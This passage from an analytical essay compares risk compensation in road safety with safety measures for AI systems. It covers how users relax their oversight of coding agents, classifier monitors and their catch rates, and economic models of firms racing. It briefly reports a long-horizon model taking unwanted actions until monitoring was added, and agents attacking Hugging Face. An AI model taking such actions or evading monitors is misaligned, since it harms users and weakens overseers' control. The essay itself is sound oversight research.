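expected crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At one crash per driver every ten years, that means around 18,000 drivers followed for a year in each group, which is feasible for a large insurer but not for a research team with cameras and a few dozen volunteers.

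Used-car buyers may be younger or poorer than first owners and drive at other times of day, so their crash rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the feature. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the two groups in cars from the last model year before the feature arrived. If used-car buyers crash 15% more than first owners in those cars too, the feature probably doesn't explain that 15%. Researchers would also need to know when each car changed hands and whether the buyer's previous car had the feature. They could get much of this from registration and insurance records, but not from crash reports alone.

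### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston criticize road safety research much more broadly. They argue that crash tests leave out drivers' decisions and that police reports cover only people who crashed. Both are therefore bad at measuring a response in which drivers crash more often.

Suppose a seat belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, but belted drivers crash 20% more often. Their overall risk of dying is 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66 of what it was, so it falls by 34%, and the extra crashes offset about a quarter of the belt's benefit. A study of police reports, which cover only crashes, would still find a 45% reduction. If the extra crashes came on gradually over five years, the study would find 45% every year, and it would look as if drivers had never changed. The study would partly detect compensation that makes crashes more severe, such as driving faster.

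This part of the critique is right and matters for any attempt to determine when a response began. But Maheshri and Winston go too far when they dismiss crash-based research as practically useless for policy. Crash tests and police reports can't be used to reliably measure the actual change in deaths, but they can help estimate the engineering effect, and calculating an offset requires both figures.

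They also lean heavily on a comparison between studies of seat belts. Crash tests and police reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of state death rates suggest about 10%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that these studies estimate different things, but deny that this can explain the gap. It could explain much of it if the lower figure describes the effect of a law on everybody. If a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, deaths fall by

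(0.775 − 0.685) ÷ 0.775 ≈ 12%

without any compensation, because most people either wore a belt already or still don't.

Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by the same 45%, deaths in cars should have fallen by 14%. They concede that the comparison leaves out other influences, but say it is hard to identify any large enough to explain the gap. Growth in traffic and the arrival of smartphones are two obvious candidates. The last people to start wearing belts may also have been unusually risky drivers, and the total for road deaths includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect.

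Cameras and sensors in ordinary cars would record how people drive on days when they don't crash. Maheshri and Winston warn that people may drive differently when they know they are being watched, and that the riskiest drivers are unlikely to volunteer. The first problem is especially serious for a study of delays, because a driver who is careful at first because of the camera and forgets about it after a month will look the same as one who is slowly compensating for new brakes. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to put the same cameras in cars without the new brakes and see whether those drivers relax as well.

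Maheshri and Winston describe a newer panel that looks promising. It counts vehicles and accidents by calendar year, model year, make, model and trim (equipment level). Manufacturers often add driver assistance to an expensive trim first. Two versions of the same car are then equally old and on the same roads in the same year, but only one has the feature. Comparing their accident rates as they age could show whether the feature's benefit shrinks. However, people who buy the more expensive trim may differ from those who don't, and the panel would still need sale dates to separate the car's age from the driver's experience with it.

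### How long to keep watching

A short study misses people who respond slowly, while a long one gives other changes more time to affect the result. Suppose a measure reaches everybody on the same day and should cut deaths by 20% if drivers behave as before. Suppose also that other causes reduce deaths by one percentage point a year and the researcher doesn't notice. One point is a twentieth of the engineering effect, so each year of unnoticed change lowers the estimated offset by another five percentage points. Missing the slow responses also makes the offset look too small.

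| Years after the measure | Actual offset | Response still to come | Error from other causes | Total shortfall from the final 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 32 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| 5 | 43 | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

All figures are in percentage points of the engineering effect. The total is smallest when

25 × e^(−(T−1)/2) = 5

which gives T ≈ 4.2 years. Even then, the study would miss about 31 of the 50 points. Choosing a better window can't rescue a study that does not know what else was happening.

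A comparison group of similar places without the measure helps far more. If it reduces the unnoticed change to 0.2 points a year, the best time to estimate the effect is later, at about 7.4 years, and the shortfall drops to about nine points. If other causes had raised deaths instead, the two errors would partly cancel, and a researcher could get the right answer by luck.

Brüde and Elvik attribute a major fall in American traffic deaths in 1973 and 1974 to the energy crisis and the 55 mph limit. This fall began only about five years after the 1968 seat belt requirement. A study of the requirement that ended before then would have caught many drivers in the middle of any slow adjustment, while a longer study would have had to separate the effect of safer cars from that of slower and less frequent driving.

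The best window also depends on how quickly people adjust, which is usually what researchers are trying to find out. Reporting the estimate for every year is therefore better than picking one end date, especially after seeing the data. The yearly pattern can also help identify the cause. Compensation should level off once drivers have settled into new habits, whereas an error in the trend keeps growing. If the benefit is still shrinking at the same pace ten years after everyone got the measure, the cause is probably something other than compensation.

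## Detecting delayed compensation in the use of AI systems

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software on its own, running commands and changing files. Suppose a developer starts using one in January and reads every command before approving it. In March the vendor adds a monitor that blocks dangerous commands, and by May she leaves the agent to work alone for an hour at a time. The monitor may not have caused this change, even though it resembles a driver following more closely after getting better brakes.

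### What counts as compensation

Users compensate if they respond to a new safeguard by giving an AI system more freedom or checking it less. Firms can do it too, for example by connecting an agent to a customer database or having fewer people review its work. But users and firms might make these changes for other reasons.

A user may check an agent less because the agent has improved. If a new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, she can sensibly check it less, with or without a monitor. Vendors can release a better model and a new safeguard on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality.

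She may also have become worse at checking. A doctor who always uses an AI system to look for growths might find fewer without it, even though he never decided to be less careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar danger for developers who rely on AI for a long time. Or she may have got used to the agent. After five hundred harmless commands, many people would stop reading new ones, whether or not a monitor was running.

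Compensation can be reasonable. If the monitor blocks nearly everything dangerous, reading fewer commands saves time and adds little risk. As with cars, whether compensation is a problem depends on how much of the safety gain it offsets.

### Users relax without a new safeguard

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes as they gain experience. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets the rise as trust growing gradually, but adds that some people may just be setting up the product the way they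 like it.

The curve plots experience in sessions, and users reach their 750th session on different dates. Nobody added a safeguard at that session, so the rise is not evidence of compensation.

It may not even show that individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged more than four a day. Suppose that a tenth of new users are heavy users who approve everything in 40% of sessions from the first day, while the others do so in 18% and never get anywhere near 750 sessions. The average for new users is then

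0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 18% ≈ 20%

and the average at 750 sessions is 40%, although nobody has changed. Following the same users over time would rule this out.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to intervening when something went wrong. A researcher who counted only approvals would therefore overestimate how much oversight these users had given up.

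Better models do not fully explain the trend either. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases. That leaves familiarity as a likely cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

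### An automatic check instead of a human one

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of these approvals with an automatic check called auto mode. A classifier, a separate AI system that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. This change is a much better case for studying compensation, because the safeguard was introduced on a known date.

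Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their attention fell within hours even though they had no automatic check to rely on, so a fall in attention after the launch of auto mode would not by itself be evidence of compensation.

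The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only six that it missed. These figures make it possible to calculate an offset.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands that get through, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers only | 910 |
| Testers and auto mode | 110 |
| Auto mode only | 116 |

Auto mode would stop 800 more commands if people kept checking as before, and 794 more if they stopped checking altogether. Even if we count every lost human check as compensation, it offsets less than 1% of the gain (6 ÷ 800).

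Developers probably look harder at commands that could damage their own projects. Suppose they catch half of the dangerous ones, including half of those the classifier misses. Giving up human checks would then still cancel only about 12% of the benefit.

Users could cancel much more of the safety benefit by giving the agent riskier work. With auto mode alone, they would lose half of the benefit if they exposed themselves to 4.4 times as many dangerous commands, and all of it at 7.8 times as many. Longer unattended runs and access to more systems could increase the number of dangerous commands, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

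Anthropic also graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness as police crash reports, which cover only people who crashed. Suppose auto mode led people to attempt riskier tasks, and they had three times as many flagged sessions for the same amount of work. There would then be 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 sessions with such harm under auto mode for every 6.3 under manual approval, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

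Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This could be a response to the safeguard, like driving further in a safer car, or busier developers may have been more likely to switch auto mode on.

People were already loosening their settings before the change. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, a researcher comparing settings seven weeks apart would have found an increase of about seven points even without a new safeguard.

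All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, and none of them tracks users by how long they have had auto mode. The release would allow a better test, because auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing the two groups week by week, before and after 14 August, could show whether users with the new default began to take more risk. Enterprise customers are an imperfect comparison for people who pay for their own subscription, though, because large companies have their own rules and administrators.

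### Code review at a company in a hurry

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they produced within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They used the AI tools' logs to date each developer's first use of AI, then compared the change in that developer's output with the change among developers whose use of AI had not changed in the same month.

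Output rose only about 12% immediately, but it was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. He and colleagues suggest that this gradual increase may be one reason short studies of AI coding tools disagree so much. Studies of risk-taking will probably have a similar problem, since developers who are still changing how they work after nine months may also still be changing how they check their work.

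The figures for code review at first look like compensation. Automated reviewers, which are AI programs that comment on proposed code, covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end. Meanwhile the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. But the company was also producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Assuming that all these figures start from the same baseline:

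| | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With a written comment, per original reviewer's share of the work | 39 | 43 |

The last row is the 65 divided by the 1.5-fold growth in reviewers. On average, each reviewer commented on slightly more pull requests, so reviewers did not become lazier. Nine times as many changes went through without a person looking at them, mostly because reviewers ran out of time.

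The review figures may still reflect some compensation. Towards the end, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which it might not have done without the automated reviewers. However, every part of the company was changing at the same time, so there was no group without the reviewers for comparison. He and his colleagues report the figures as a description of the company and do not attribute them to any one cause.

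Developers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but hidden flaws may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

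Three major models came out during the study period, and He and colleagues also could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. They tested for an effect in August 2025, when no major model was released, and found a jump as large as those for the real releases. Any study that attributes a change in behaviour to a particular release should show that no similar change appears at a time without one.

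### Theories in which firms use up the safety

The theory is much more developed than the evidence. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always make AI systems safer. In their model, firms competing to build AI can trade safety for performance. After a breakthrough, a firm can keep performance the same and get a safer system, or it can build a more powerful system and accept more risk to beat its rivals. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the online version, calls this risk compensation and explains that it can cancel the entire safety benefit.

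A simpler model shows how this can happen even without a rival. Let x be the performance a firm chooses and a·x the chance of a disaster, in which case the firm earns nothing. Its expected gain is

x × (1 − a·x)

This is largest at x = 1 ÷ (2a), where the chance of a disaster is one half. If a safeguard halves a, the firm doubles x and the risk stays the same. Now suppose existing technology limits every firm to an x of at most 1.5.

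| Danger per unit of performance (a) | Performance chosen (x) | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.125 | 1.5 | 18.8% |

The 50% comes only from the simple formula. The limit on performance also matters in the model by Trager and colleagues, and it is the main reply to their worry. A firm that has reached the limit cannot use a safeguard to go further, so the safeguard reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when firms care little about safety, because such firms are already going as fast as they can. If the research also raises the limit, some compensation returns. In the model, a safeguard can leave the world in more danger, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers quite restrictive.

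How much extra performance uses up a safeguard depends on how strongly the two conflict. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) measures this with a number θ (the Greek letter theta): for the same spending on safety, 1% more performance lowers safety by θ%. If a safeguard raises safety by 20% at every level of performance, a firm cancels it by multiplying performance by

1.2^(1/θ)

With θ = 2, a rise in performance of about 10% is enough to cancel the gain. With θ = 0.5, the firm would need a 44% rise, and with θ at or below zero, no rise would be enough.

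*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safeguard that lowered the risk might therefore move them from restraint to racing. That response would be sudden, whereas drivers adjust gradually.

Safety rules can backfire in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak safety standard can do so if it applies only to firms that adapt a general AI system for particular uses. It also finds that suitable standards for both those firms and the system's creator raise safety above what either would achieve without regulation, so the theory does not imply that safety rules are pointless.

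Most of this work compares where firms end up with and without a safeguard, so it doesn't estimate how long they take to get there. Modeling Cooperation's story of a wasted breakthrough jumps ahead "several years". A safeguard could do a lot of good in those years, as the equation for Wilde's loop showed for road safety.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer a stranger argument, which does not need anybody to become less careful. A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling in the end, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. They apply this to AI in four steps:

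1. A serious failure will happen at some point, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safeguards postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or to aircraft maintenance checklists, because neither helps anything grow more dangerous. They also accept ordinary measures that limit damage, unless those measures speed up the development of more powerful AI.

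Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people at some point, and that perfection gets harder to reach the closer people get to it. This is their answer to the objections that safety might improve faster than danger grows, that people can limit the damage, or that the first failure is not all that matters. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sooner or later get ahead by chance.

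Their answer to the last reply is the weakest. They say that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every later climb too. Suppose that failures happen at a rate of 0.4 a year, and that the damage from a failure grows by about 10% a year. The expected damage from the first failure is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) ≈ 1.33

times what it would be today. A safeguard that halves the rate to 0.2 raises this to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 2, so the first failure is indeed expected to be 50% worse. But if failures can recur, there will be half as many over the next ten years, and the total expected damage will be half as large. Only the argument's focus on the first failure makes the safeguard look harmful. That focus is reasonable if the first failure would end AI development, or if a small one would frighten people into being much more careful.

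If safeguards mainly postpone a disaster, researchers would observe only the safeguards' benefits until the disaster happened, a measurement problem that traffic researchers did not face.

### Mistakes that are cheap to undo

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) raises a concern about agents whose errors other software can automatically reverse, for example by cancelling a payment. Developers have to decide how sure an agent must be of the user's wishes before it acts without asking. If mistakes are very easy to undo, developers may let the agent guess more often.

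Once automatic recovery makes mistakes less costly, a developer that counts only its own losses may have the agent ask too few questions. Suppose a wrong action costs $100 and a question takes $1 worth of the user's time. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If automatic recovery cuts the cost of a mistake to $10, it is sensible to ask only above 10%. But if the $10 is only the developer's share, and users and other firms bear another $40, the threshold should be 2%, and a developer that sets it at 10% allows far too many mistakes.

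Bhatia and Neuman propose keeping automatic recovery but having every reversal leave a lasting mark on the agent's reputation score, just as airlines record near misses in which nobody was hurt. They also point out that constant questions train people to approve without reading, so asking less often could improve the remaining checks. They acknowledge that the effect they fear is a hypothesis, and they have not measured it in systems that people use.

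### Giving a paused model its freedom back

Institutions can also give an AI system more freedom after they add a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for days. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

The company then built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and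 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

Whether this is compensation depends on the starting point. OpenAI accepted more risk than during the pause because it had better protection. But the risk was probably lower than in the first period of use, when access was similar and there was less protection. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards together, so nobody can tell how much freedom the monitor alone justified.

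A few weeks is too short a time to show whether staff gradually come to rely on the monitor. OpenAI deliberately made the first version strict and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less, which OpenAI says has not weakened the protection. Such adjustments could gradually relax the protection, and a record of what the monitor missed after each one would reveal this.

Risk compensation can also make firms more cautious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company felt more urgency about safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

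### Half a response per version

Electronic stability control takes about 39 years to reach nearly all American cars, but a software company can switch on a safeguard for most of its customers in a day. The exposure lag almost disappears, but if everybody gets the safeguard on the same morning, there is no comparison group. Time since adoption is then the same as calendar time, so anything else that happens that week is a possible cause of any change in their behavior.

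Logs are a clearer advantage because they let a vendor see how long an agent runs unattended, which systems it can reach and how often the user interrupts it, even on days when nothing goes wrong. But an approval looks the same in the log whether the user read the command carefully or clicked without looking. Researchers can tell the difference by planting harmless commands that look dangerous, as in the experiment with the 1,053 testers.

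The biggest difficulty is that models change so fast. The three major models in He and colleagues' study came out in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a version lasts seven weeks and that users adjust to a safeguard with a time constant of ten weeks, starting at once. When the next version arrives, they have completed

1 − e^(−7/10) ≈ 50%

of their eventual response. A study that averages over all seven weeks would catch even less of it.

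| Life of a version | Response reached at the end | Average response over the version's life |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 33% | 18% |
| 7 weeks | 50% | 28% |
| 11 weeks | 67% | 39% |
| 26 weeks | 93% | 64% |

So if users would eventually cancel 40% of a safeguard's benefit, a study of one seven-week version would put the offset at about 11%.

If users keep adjusting through each new release, they will have reached 75% of their full response after two versions and 88% after three. If each release instead makes them cautious enough to lose half of their adjustment, they will eventually swing between about one third and two thirds of the full response. The ten weeks are a guess, because nobody has measured a time constant for compensation among users of AI.

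### A study that could find the delay

A vendor could separate these causes by releasing a safeguard in stages, separately from other changes. Suppose it has a new monitor for its coding agent and 2,000 teams willing to take part. It randomly assigns the teams to five groups of 400. One group gets the monitor in each of weeks 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the fifth gets it when the study ends. Everyone on a team should get the monitor at the same time, because colleagues share settings and advice. All groups get each new version of the model on the same day.

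In week 20, the groups will have had the monitor for 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 weeks while using the same model. Researchers can report results by time since adoption and compare each group only with teams that do not yet have the monitor. This avoids the problem in studies of seat belt laws, where states that were still adapting served as the comparison for states that adopted the laws later.

The monitor can run silently for teams that are still waiting, recording what it would have blocked. It should block the most destructive commands for everyone, and the researchers should leave those out of the comparison. The silent records would provide something that road researchers never had, which is a direct estimate of the engineering effect. Say that waiting teams have 100 incidents per million sessions and the monitor would have prevented 60 of them. If teams that have had it for 30 weeks have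 55 incidents, the actual reduction is 45, and

offset = 1 − 45 ÷ 60 = 25%

Half of the teams in each stage could receive an announcement about the monitor, while the rest would find out only when it blocks something. In Janssen's computer task, people who knew that the risk had fallen adapted almost at once, and the others took much longer. If teams respond the same way, the two halves should differ most in the first weeks.

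Serious incidents are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare to date a response. At a rate of 100 per million sessions, distinguishing a 50% reduction from a 25% one, with the usual 80% chance of success, requires

2.80² × (0.50 + 0.75) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 157

expected incidents at the unprotected rate, or about 1.6 million sessions in each group. If 400 teams of ten people each run 20 sessions per person a week, that takes almost 20 weeks.

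Researchers can detect changes in checking much sooner. If the share of sessions that nobody reviews rises from 20% to 25%, they need about 1,100 independent sessions in each group to detect it. Sessions by the same person resemble each other, so the study might need seven times as many, but 400 teams would still produce that many in a day or two. Researchers could publish weekly figures for unreviewed sessions, unattended running time, access to sensitive systems and planted commands that users catch, but they would have only one or two estimates for incidents over the whole study.

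Both kinds of measure are necessary, because less checking may do very little harm, as in the tester experiment.

The researchers should set the length of the observation window before the study begins. If the response has a time constant of ten weeks, observing each group for 30 weeks after adoption would capture 95% of it, so a study whose last group starts using the AI system in week 15 would run for 45 weeks.

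### What would count against compensation

The pattern across groups should help to identify the cause.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups check less, at the same pace | Familiarity with the agent |
| All groups check less after a new model arrives | A better model |
| In a test without the monitor, experienced users try as hard as before but catch fewer planted commands | Loss of skill |
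| Teams with the monitor check less or take on riskier work, and the gap grows with time since adoption | Compensation |

These can happen together. A monitor could lead people to check less and then lose the skill of checking, so the test of skill should include teams that never had the monitor.

Suppose supporters of the compensation hypothesis predict before the study that users will cancel at least a fifth of the monitor's benefit within 30 weeks. If the 95% confidence interval for the offset at 30 weeks runs from −5% to 12%, they were wrong about this monitor and these users. If it runs from −10% to 45%, the study was too small to show whether the prediction was right, so sceptics cannot cite it as support. If the supporters reply that users need longer than 30 weeks, they should name a new deadline before the vendor gives the monitor to the last 400 teams, because after that there will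 be no comparison group.
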